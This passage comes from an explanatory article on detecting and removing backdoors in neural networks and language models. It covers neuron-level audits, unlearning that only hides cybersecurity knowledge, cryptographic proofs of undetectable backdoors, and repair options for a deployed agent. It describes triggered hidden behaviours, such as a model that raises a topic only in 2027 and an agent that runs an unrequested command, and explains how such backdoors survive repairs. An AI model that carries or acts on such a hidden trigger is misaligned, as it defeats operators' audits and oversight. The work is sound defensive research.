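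In this account, the last layer was messy because of faults in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. When Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same pictures, but with later design improvements, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things. This is fairly strong evidence against superposition in these networks, because a shortage of neurons should cause it.

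Cammarata explains most of the remaining odd mixtures by how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common.

For language models, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related ones, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The word "pole" refers to the way neurons work in many current models. Such a neuron calculates its activation as

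a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the list of numbers the neuron receives, g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate, and the second can be positive or negative. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two poles and judges each separately. This matters for pruning. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative has two clean poles, but pruning it removes both jobs.

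The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, which Cammarata considers related. Cammarata warns against relying on the exact number and says it changes with how many weak activations one includes.

### Predicting when a neuron will fire

Cammarata and four colleagues published more systematic measurements in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks, called experts. They first tested whether weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

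Next, they traced which parts of the model drive each neuron and which parts use its output, and grouped a neuron's activations into "modes" that involve similar connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron from experiments on it, and the researchers checked what the descriptions could predict:

- A judge model that had only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
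- Predicted activations, used in place of the real ones where the neuron fires strongly, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
- Agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Telling relevant passages from random ones is fairly easy, since random text seldom mentions the neuron's subject. The other two results are more impressive because they show that the descriptions capture something about how strongly a neuron fires and what causes it to fire.

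Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic, and describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. A backdoor could similarly be a rare mode of an otherwise ordinary neuron. If the trigger never appears in the text an agent uses to study the neuron, the description will probably leave it out and still predict the neuron's activations on ordinary text very well.

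### What a neuron adds to the answer

A list of inputs that activate a neuron shows only half of what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, concentrate on the other half, its output. An MLP neuron with activation a adds

a × w

to the residual stream, where w is a list of weights that training has fixed. The neuron can add more or less of w, or subtract it, but it can't add anything else.

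Shone and Dunlap translated these output vectors into words with the J-lens, a tool that shows which words a vector makes the model more likely to produce. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the answer "John" more likely both on questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by its inputs, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't include the name.

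Shone and Dunlap checked whether a single vector could promote two unrelated words at once, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That figure covers individual firings of a neuron. It doesn't measure how many purposes one neuron serves over thousands of prompts, all of which would be affected by pruning it. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers, so someone reading the model doesn't need a new set of meanings for each layer.

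The researchers also tested whether facts are readable. For 15 of 18 facts, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model get the fact wrong, according to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. After the researchers disturbed the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American author. The neurons that still worked apparently held enough related information to produce a plausible wrong answer.

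Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. In one of their tests, about 100 neurons were enough to control a behaviour. Someone trying to remove a backdoor may therefore be able to study neurons directly, without training a second network that only approximates the first.

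### Replies and remaining disagreements

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that compression is needed much more in the residual stream because every layer uses it to pass on information. If this is right, the two-neuron example describes two numbers in the residual stream better than two neurons. A trigger's signal could then overlap with other signals as it passes between layers, even if every neuron in those layers were readable.

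Other researchers still treat polysemantic neurons as a central obstacle. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measure how far apart a neuron's activations are for different concepts, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and largest when they don't overlap. The edge-detecting neuron from the sign classifier outputs between 0 and 2 on ordinary signs and 10 on a sign with a sticker, so the distance between its activations for those two kinds of input would be high. Someone repairing the network might then cap the neuron's output at 2 instead of pruning it.

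inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, criticizes Goodfire's sparsity measurements more specifically, pointing out that they come from one model, and repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured the fewest neurons a model can keep on each token without its loss rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families without mixture-of-experts layers.

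The model that Tigges and colleagues studied looks less sparse when all of its active neurons are counted. Their test did not alter the one expert that processes every token. With this expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. inneratom-ai found that neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models looked selective largely because each model had sorted the tokens before sending them to the experts.

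These results mean that reading a large model takes more work than you would expect from the percentages, and that a person who wants to know why it gave one answer may have to consider a great many neurons. They don't show that the neurons are unreadable, because a model could use 286,000 neurons for each token and every one could have a clear purpose.

For backdoors, a more serious objection is that an explanation may work on ordinary documents but fail on the few inputs that trigger the backdoor. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether Goodfire's explanations also hold for malicious prompts, gibberish and "glitch tokens", which are tokens that make models behave strangely. Backdoor triggers are often strings like these.

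### Comparing each neuron with its earlier self

Someone repairing a model doesn't need to read every neuron if they can find the suspicious ones. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down completely into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

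In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Their test models included some with backdoors, some that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and some that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired during pre-training. A neuron that promoted certain words before fine-tuning generally still promotes them, but the model may now use it in new situations.

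This makes hidden behaviour easier to find, because labels from the base model remain useful. To measure how much it helps, the researchers gave an AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, 68 sets of LoRA corrections, called adapters. According to 凤凰网, 58 of them contained a hidden behaviour and ten were clean. The auditor examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools:

| What the auditor could use | Correct identifications |
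|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, and neuron readings | 75% |

One of the models had a backdoor that made it bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared. With neuron readings, the auditor still identified the behaviour all three times. Neuron readings can therefore sometimes reveal what a model has learned to do before anyone has found the trigger.

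The result depends on having a clean base model. It comes from adapters, many of which probably add little to a model besides the hidden behaviour. The same kind of model also served as auditor and judge, although the judge had a description of each model's training. The percentages cover only models with a hidden behaviour, so they don't show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a clean one.

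Reading neurons was less helpful for some other tasks. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons chosen without any training usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword searches. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Matching trained methods may be a low standard for disabling a backdoor, because Harabor and colleagues did no better with a trained probe direction than with random ones.

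### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Developers also use unlearning to try to remove dangerous knowledge from models, and a readable neuron can show whether that knowledge is gone. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been through unlearning on cybersecurity and concluded that most of the methods hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

The usual test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, and some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. As 凤凰网 explains, the researchers removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. They looked only at questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of these questions.

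A correct answer might sometimes rank first only because it is the most natural-sounding text. Changing the models' internals gave better evidence of what knowledge remained. In some models, the researchers returned a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, they removed a single direction along which unlearning had shifted the activations, and the share of correct answers ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Neither change could have taught the models any cybersecurity, so the knowledge must still have been there.

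The methods hid it in two ways. Those that looked most successful on the multiple-choice test made the model disrupt its own calculations on cybersecurity text, much as a backdoor responds to a trigger. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR instead let the answer form in the middle layers and suppressed it near the output. They did this by amplifying neurons that are active on all text, by a factor of 3 to 50 for the first three methods and by a factor of hundreds for TAR.

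The same thing could happen when someone trains a model to ignore a backdoor. The attack success rate would then be low only because new behaviour was suppressing the backdoor, and a small later change to the weights might restore it. Deeb and Roger found in 2024 that this can happen with knowledge. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, and accuracy on the other, unrelated facts returned to 88% of its original level.

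A backdoor may be easier to erase completely than cybersecurity knowledge. It may be a single rule learned from a few hundred examples, while cybersecurity knowledge consists of many facts learned from a great deal of text. Still, the unlearning results show that testing a model's answers isn't enough to tell whether a repair has erased something or only hidden it.

### Readable neurons that are still shared

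If Goodfire and Anthropic are right, the common explanation for why backdoors are hard to remove overstates how unreadable neurons are. But a backdoor could still be hard to remove even if its neurons are readable. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "John" whenever a certain phrase appears in a question. The model could do this by activating the neuron that already promotes "John". Anyone with the J-lens could read one clear meaning in that neuron's output, but pruning the neuron would also weaken the model's answers about the Gospel of John and the password cracker John the Ripper.

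The finding that fine-tuning reuses existing neurons suggests that this case is realistic. The model with the Israeli-food backdoor probably uses neurons that already promoted words about food or Israel. Because such neurons still do what they did before the attack, they are good clues for an auditor, but pruning them would also remove their original function.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified about 5% of neurons as important for safe behaviour in several language models. Patching the activations of only these neurons restored more than 90% of the models' safety performance without affecting their general ability. Many of the same neurons were also among the most important for helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness required different patterns of activation. The researchers could find the neurons and use them to change the models' behaviour, but pruning them would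 probably have damaged both safety and helpfulness.

Reading neurons can help a repairer find connections to cut instead of neurons to remove. In the three-neuron example, deleting two weights disabled the backdoor and left every clean answer correct. Someone who knew which neurons recognised the attacker's phrase could try to cut their connection to the "John" neuron. In a real model, that connection may run through the residual stream and many intermediate neurons, most of which also carry other information. If a backdoor is as spread out as the facts that Shone and Dunlap tested, dozens or hundreds of readable neurons may contribute to it, and cutting one path may leave others working.

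A neuron can also be separable without being readable. The detector in the made-up sign reader outputs zero on every clean sign, so pruning it would do no harm, but an agent that studied it with ordinary pictures would have nothing to describe.

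## Whether a backdoor can be removed without being found

Pruning and retraining can remove backdoors that nobody has located, but they aren't guaranteed to. Theoretical computer scientists have tried to prove when removal must work and when it can't. Their proofs rely on assumptions about the attacker, the defender and the task, and these assumptions mostly fit simple mathematical models better than real networks.

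### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors in some models that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with the complete model and its training data. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

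Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that when defenders can see the weights, this result covers only networks with one hidden layer. They prove a similar result for some deep networks, where even unlimited computing power would hardly help to tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor. The first layer of these networks has to be random and fixed, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoor is also unusual because it lets its owner change an input a great deal while hardly changing the output.

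A buyer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to neutralise it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest demanding a mathematical proof that the supplier followed the agreed training procedure and made its random choices honestly. Producing the proof would take far more work than the training, and the proof wouldn't help a buyer who also relies on the supplier to design the training. The buyer could instead train the model a little further, but some undetectable backdoors survive that. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt triggers that depend on small, precise changes, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change.

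### Getting the right answer from an unreliable model

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a defender can sometimes remove backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from 1980s research on programs that correct their own errors.

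Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gets a random 15% of the problems wrong. To find x + y, pick a random number u and have the program calculate

(x + u) + (y − u)

For 37 + 25 with u = 90, the steps are 37 + 90 = 27, 25 − 90 = 35 and 27 + 35 = 62, all modulo 100. If the program gets these three steps right, the result is correct even if it gets 37 + 25 wrong when computing it directly. Each step fails about 15% of the time, so at least 55% of attempts succeed. A majority vote over many values of u is therefore almost certain to be right, and nobody has to find out which problems the program gets wrong.

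A backdoor is harder to deal with because the attacker chooses the errors. An attacker could corrupt every problem that begins with 37, and then no choice of u would help. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this for tasks where the correct answer is nearly a linear function of n inputs, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. To answer an input x*, they choose two random points on a straight line with x*, in such a way that each point alone is equally likely to be anywhere among the possible inputs. The model is accurate on most inputs, so it is probably accurate at both points. If they lie at distances r₁ and r₂ from x* and the model's answers there are a₁ and a₂, the answer at x* should be

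(r₂a₁ − r₁a₂) / (r₂ − r₁)

The defender repeats this and takes the median. Adding noise to x* would be less safe, because the attacker may have corrupted all the points near it.

The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n. Apart from a negligible chance of failure, every input gets an answer within δ of a fixed clean function, even if the attacker targeted that input. But the model has to be accurate to within δ/20n on most inputs, because the calculation magnifies errors when points lie at nearly the same distance from x*, as random points in many dimensions tend to do. For example, if two points are at distances of 0.98 and 0.99, errors of 0.001 in opposite directions become an error of almost 0.2 at x*.

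The same approach works for polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points, but the errors can grow much faster. For a quadratic function of 100 inputs, the proof requires the model to be about four billion times as accurate as the corrected answers.

### Rebuilding a model without its backdoor

Correcting answers in this way leaves the backdoor in the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also describe a method that produces a clean new model for tasks with yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 and −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of the inputs, like x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. The method works when the correct labels are close to a function whose weights are all either zero or at least τ in size. Shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs fit this description.

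Take a classifier that should answer −1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both −1:

f(x) = 0.5 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₁x₂

Suppose an attacker reverses its answer whenever ten other inputs are all −1, which happens for one in 1,024 random inputs. This changes 4,096 weights by about 0.001 each, so the four original weights stay close to 0.5 and all the others stay close to zero.

The defender can remove the backdoor without looking for it. They first query the model using an algorithm by Goldreich and Levin, which efficiently finds the products with large weights. They then discard the model, estimate the weights of those products from clean labelled examples, and build a new classifier from these estimates.

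The attacker can't prevent this without making the model noticeably inaccurate. The proof requires a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)², which limits the change in any weight to τ/3. Weights that belong to the correct function then stay above 2τ/3 and the others below τ/3, so a cut-off at τ/2 always selects the same products. In the example, τ is 0.5, so the error may be at most 0.0069. The backdoor's error is 4/1,024, or 0.0039, which is within that limit. The attacker's changes therefore have almost no effect on the new model, which depends on the task and the clean examples.

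### Which tasks allow this

A defender can check a model's accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples, but usually has to assume that the task has the structure the proofs require. The proofs also assume that all inputs in the permitted range are equally likely, which is far from true of photographs or sentences.

Removing a backdoor is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model. It seems to do so for some rules with yes-or-no inputs that researchers believe nobody can learn efficiently from random examples alone. But Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that any method that only queries the model fails to beat retraining on at least one task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, querying the model on one input reveals nothing about the correct answer for another.

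They leave open whether tasks with suitable structure are common in practice. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes an automated search for relations like the one used for addition. The search tests programs on random values and formally verifies the relations it finds. For an image classifier, such a relation would have to give the label of one photograph from the labels of random others, and it is hard to see what relation could do that.

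*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detection and mitigation as defences against harmful inputs that arrive while a model is in use. The two are equivalent for classification, but for at least one generative task only mitigation works. The result doesn't cover planted backdoors, but it shows that it can be possible to fix a problem that can't be detected.

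### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has to decide whether a particular input sets off a backdoor. For a yes-or-no classifier, knowing this is enough to correct the answer. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
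2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer at x* and differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete function. The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who knew it from the start could make the original and backdoored functions look interchangeable. This randomness also makes the game less realistic, since an attacker who puts a yellow square on a stop sign has chosen the trigger.

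With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

To win, the defender runs the function it received on a sample of random inputs, learns from the results to predict the answer to the suspect input, and repeats this with new samples. If most predictions differ from the function's actual answer, the defender reports a backdoor. Each sample contains about 1/(5ε) inputs, few enough that it usually includes none whose answers the attacker changed. For a VC dimension of 10 and an ε of one in 100,000, the proof shows that the defender's chance of losing is at most about 0.15%.

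If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class, it also provides an efficient defence. But defence can be easier than learning, as decision trees show. In a decision tree, an input passes through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the backdoor changes the answer for at most one in 2⁴⁰ inputs. Every input that follows the same paths as the trigger through both the original and the backdoored tree gets a changed answer. For these inputs to be rare enough, the two paths must contain at least 40 questions in total, so at least one path must have 20 or more. A random input follows such a long path in the original tree at most 0.1% of the time, so the long path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender only has to count the questions on the input's path and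 report a backdoor if there are 20 or more.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the model reaches its answer. An attacker can make such defences harder. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula with a backdoor that responds to a single input. Each part of the formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one eighth of the time, so a search for dormant parts would find none. Rewriting the formula reveals a part that is active on the trigger and almost never otherwise.

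### When hiding the mechanism defeats the defender

No efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small circuits made of logic gates. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and that an attacker can use indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites circuits so that no efficient method can distinguish between two rewritten circuits with the same behaviour. The attacker can then change the circuit's answer to a single input, and an efficient defender who has the whole circuit and the suspect input can do hardly better than guess whether that input triggers the backdoor.

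A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win this game, so the circuit contains enough information to expose the backdoor, but nobody can extract it in a reasonable time. This is the strongest theoretical support for the idea that opacity protects backdoors. However, Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce circuits like these, though training might still hide a mechanism less thoroughly. They also note that information about how the attacker built the circuit could make the trigger easy to find.

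Attackers who only poison data can't hide a trigger rule this well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if poisoned labels can teach a model to recognise triggers, a defender can learn the same rule by running the attacker's training procedure on as many labelled examples of their own as the attacker used. The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit weights or distort the poisoned inputs to suit a secret rule.

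Kaneko tested this by training four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a fixed reply to certain lists of 16 numbers. In one version, the model had to reply this way if the number in a secret position was 512 or higher. After training with 10,000 triggers, the models were right on 86% to 94% of new lists, and defenders with as many examples were right on 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The models memorised many of the training examples but did no better than guessing on new lists, so the rule was useless as a backdoor. The defenders did no better than guessing either.

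Since defenders usually have no triggered examples, Kaneko also used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and then checked how the backdoored model responded. This worked for triggers of up to eight strings appearing together, but mostly failed for ten. Recovering the rule doesn't remove the backdoor, but defenders can use it to create triggered examples for unlearning.

### Why NP-hardness says little about trained networks

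*Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* proves that searching a network's weights for hidden bad behaviour can be very hard, even with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The task is to decide whether any input can raise the network's output to a given threshold.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a 3SAT puzzle, each variable is true or false, and the solver has to satisfy a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". For each variable, four neurons contribute

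−2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2 ReLU(−x − 1)

This reaches its maximum of 1 only when x is 1 (true) or −1 (false). Each clause adds a neuron that lowers the output if the clause is false. For the clause above, it contributes

−ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2)

which is −1 if x₁ and x₂ are false and x₃ is true, and zero for every other combination. With n variables, the output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. An efficient method that worked on every network would therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle, and with it every other problem in the class NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists.

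But this result only concerns the worst case. A method could fail on networks built from hard puzzles and still work on almost every network produced by ordinary training. Similarly, software routinely solves practical 3SAT puzzles with thousands of variables, although no known method is fast on all of them. The proof gives no reason to think that training on photographs or text produces weights that encode hard puzzles. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* reports a conjecture that detection is easy in the average case, but nobody has proved this.

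The problem in the proof also differs from finding a planted backdoor because ordinary networks have adversarial examples. For many kinds of bad output, the answer would be yes even if nobody had tampered with the model. The cryptographic results are more relevant to security because they apply to the models an attacker would produce, not only to the hardest cases.

Designing a repair can be harder still in the worst case. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether a modification of limited size can prevent a model from revealing secret information in response to any permitted prompt, while keeping a list of harmless outputs exactly the same. This problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class researchers believe is harder than NP, because a solver must both find a change and verify that it works on every permitted prompt. Again,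 this worst-case result is only weak evidence about typical models, and most repairers would accept small changes to harmless outputs.

### Understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient

The classifier with yes-or-no inputs shows that removing a backdoor doesn't require understanding the suspect model. The defender never looks at the model's weights or learns that it has a backdoor. They do need to know something about the task, in this case the form of the correct answers and the labels of some clean examples.

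Understanding the model isn't enough either. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagine a tax authority that buys a model to decide which returns to audit. The supplier has secretly added a list of people not to audit. Even if the whole model were a readable table of names and decisions, an official would need other evidence about the people in it to tell which decisions the supplier had tampered with.

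Tests by Xiao and colleagues showed that even someone who knows which behaviour is wrong and which neurons produce it may not be able to prune those neurons without damaging the model's other behaviour. Someone who fully understood a model and knew all the right answers could write a clean replacement, but that takes much more knowledge than finding the backdoor does.

Understanding how a model works can still greatly reduce the computation and data a defence needs. Counting the questions in a decision tree takes a single run of the model and no labelled examples, while a defence based on learning needs many. Nobody has found a comparably simple check for large neural networks that is proven to work.

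## Repairing a model that is already in use

The operator of a deployed model has to choose a repair without proof that it will work. Suppose a company runs an agent built on a downloaded language model, and one night the agent runs a command that nobody asked for. The company has one odd log entry and no known trigger. These are its choices:

| Option | What the operator needs | What it can break |
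|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | A saved copy from before the backdoor arrived | Whatever the model has learned since |
| Retrain from scratch | Clean training data and a great deal of computing power | Any behaviour that the new training doesn't reproduce |
| Prune | The weights and usually some clean examples | Abilities that depend on the pruned neurons |
| Fine-tune | The weights, clean examples and, ideally, the trigger | Abilities that the examples don't cover |
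| Edit particular weights | The weights and an estimate of where the backdoor is | Normal behaviour that uses the same weights |
| Keep the model and restrict it | Control over the software around the model | Tasks that need the blocked inputs or permissions |

A company that uses the model only through a provider's interface can't change the weights. It can restrict the model or switch to another version, but only the provider can attempt the other repairs.

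### Going back or starting again

Restoring an earlier version works if that version is older than the backdoor. This is easiest when the backdoor arrived in a LoRA adapter. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, planted backdoors in adapters for several language models, then set each adapter's matrix B to zero, which leaves only the original weights. The attack success rate, which had been between 60.4% and 100%, fell to zero. The company would also lose everything useful the adapter had taught the model. If the attacker poisoned the pre-training data, restoring an earlier version doesn't help because every saved version contains the backdoor.

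The operator also has to know that the saved copy is genuine. In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), the code asks developers to release cryptographic hashes of model components and to record where and when they collected public training data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the developer released, but not that the training data was clean.

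Retraining on the same data would plant the backdoor again, so the company would first have to find the poisoned examples or replace the data. It takes less work to train a new model to copy the old one on clean inputs, as MEDIC does, and the copy usually doesn't pick up the backdoor. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on image models that survives this copying. Its trigger uses patterns that are already common in clean pictures, so the copy learned the backdoor too, and the attack still succeeded more than 96% of the time.

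### Changing the weights

Pruning is riskier for someone who doesn't have the trigger. In *TARE*, Xu and colleagues ran Adversarial Neuron Pruning on networks without a working backdoor. The networks lost 2.49 points of accuracy when the researchers used attack success rates to decide how much to prune, and 6.44 points without those rates, which an operator wouldn't normally have.

Fine-tuning on clean examples can fail to remove a backdoor even with plenty of data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested this on backdoored agents in two benchmarks. After the agents were trained on thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate was still above 90% on τ-Bench and was 100% on WebArena. The attackers had poisoned a large share of the original training data (50% and 25%, respectively), so the backdoors may have been unusually strong.

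Editing particular weights can be much faster. Fu and Gao remove one direction u, a vector of length 1, from the output of each adapted weight matrix:

B′ = B − u uᵀB

To estimate u without the trigger, the method adds harmless endings such as "thank you" to ordinary prompts and looks for the direction in which the adapter's output changes most. This works because each adapter matrix amplifies one direction much more than the others, regardless of the prompt's ending. The edit took less than five seconds and lowered the attack success rate on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 60.4% to zero. On Spark-X2.6-4B, the rate fell only from 17.5% to 16.2%.

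The Qwen adapter has eight internal channels, which act as neurons. Pruning the least active channel in each matrix left an attack success rate of 49.2%, and pruning the one most sensitive to the trigger left 28.7%. The backdoor was therefore spread over several channels, but a single direction per matrix was enough to disable it.

The main trigger direction also contributes to normal behaviour. Fu and Gao measured the squared cosine between it and the main direction of the adapter's output on clean prompts. It averaged 0.55, whereas two random directions in an eight-dimensional space would average 0.125. The overlap may partly reflect the adapter's tendency to amplify one direction for every input. Even so, removing the trigger direction also removes some of what the adapter does on clean prompts. In another adapter, trained to answer in a fixed format, 86% of answers still had the right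 format after the edit, compared with 94% after a version of fine-pruning that Fu and Gao had tuned using the trigger. With only 50 test prompts, that difference could be due to chance.

### Keeping the model and limiting the damage

The company can restrict what the model does while it is still investigating whether there is a backdoor. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists Microsoft's advice: give agents only the permissions they need, run the code they write in isolated sandboxes, limit outgoing network traffic, and require human approval for actions with serious consequences. If the network limits block the attacker's server, the agent can't download anything from it, whatever the trigger was.

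Restricting an agent's permissions makes it less useful. An agent that has to wait for approval can't work through the night, and a person who approves hundreds of commands may overlook a bad one. Restrictions also don't help when the harm is in the answer itself, as with a misread traffic sign or bad medical advice. Filtering the inputs can help if the operator knows the trigger, but a filter that looks for a particular phrase would miss a trigger that is a poetic style.

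### What a low attack success rate leaves untested

A repair usually counts as successful if the attack success rate is low afterwards. That rate covers only the tested triggers, and Microsoft argues that detection is meaningful only if it assumes nothing about the trigger or the behaviour.

Testing triggers that resemble the real one may not be enough. In Fu and Gao's 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, before any repair, the exact trigger worked every time, but the attack success rate averaged only 5.4% over 20 varied endings. Someone who tested the model with similar endings might have concluded that it had already been repaired. The smallest model reacted to many more of the endings, so results from small models can make such tests seem more reliable than they are.

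Removing one backdoor is also little evidence that others are gone. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested this on a poisoned retriever, the part of a search system that picks documents for a language model. The researchers planted a second backdoor, which reached a 100% success rate, and then trained the retriever to unlearn it. Its success rate fell to 0%, but the original backdoor survived. The dummy-backdoor defence of Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues relies on the planted and original backdoors disappearing together, which happened in their language models when both backdoors caused the same behaviour. The retriever study adapted a method designed for image classifiers, and a different adaptation might work better.

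The number of tests matters too. If a backdoor still works on a share q of triggered prompts, the chance of seeing no successful attack in n independent tests is

(1 − q)ⁿ

When q is 20%, that probability is about 7% with 12 prompts and about two in ten billion with 100. Many of Fu and Gao's tests used 12 prompts, though they confirmed their main result with 1,000.

### Repaired models that quickly relearn the backdoor

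A repair can stop a backdoor from working and still leave most of it in the weights. In the three-neuron network, the backdoor works only if its two weights to T are above 15. Lowering both from 20 to 14 brings the attack success rate to zero, because a triggered F picture then scores 17 for T and 20 for F. But training could restore the backdoor by raising each weight by a little more than 1, while in a network that never had the backdoor, it would have to raise both from zero to above 15. The loss on a poisoned F picture is about 3 in the repaired network and 45 in the clean one.

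In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Min, Qin and colleagues looked for such remnants in image classifiers. They repaired backdoored networks with five methods, then trained the repaired networks for five passes over 1,000 pictures, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. The attack success rate rose back to about 82% on average after Adversarial Neuron Pruning and about 85% after Feature Shift Tuning, which some of the same researchers had introduced a year earlier. Clean networks given the same training hardly learned the backdoor.

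Networks that the researchers had repaired with the real trigger and correct labels also resisted. In one set of tests, their average attack success rate was 1.34% after the repair and 2.22% after the extra training. To find out why, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each backdoored network with those of its repaired version:

W(t) = (1 − t) W_backdoored + t W_repaired

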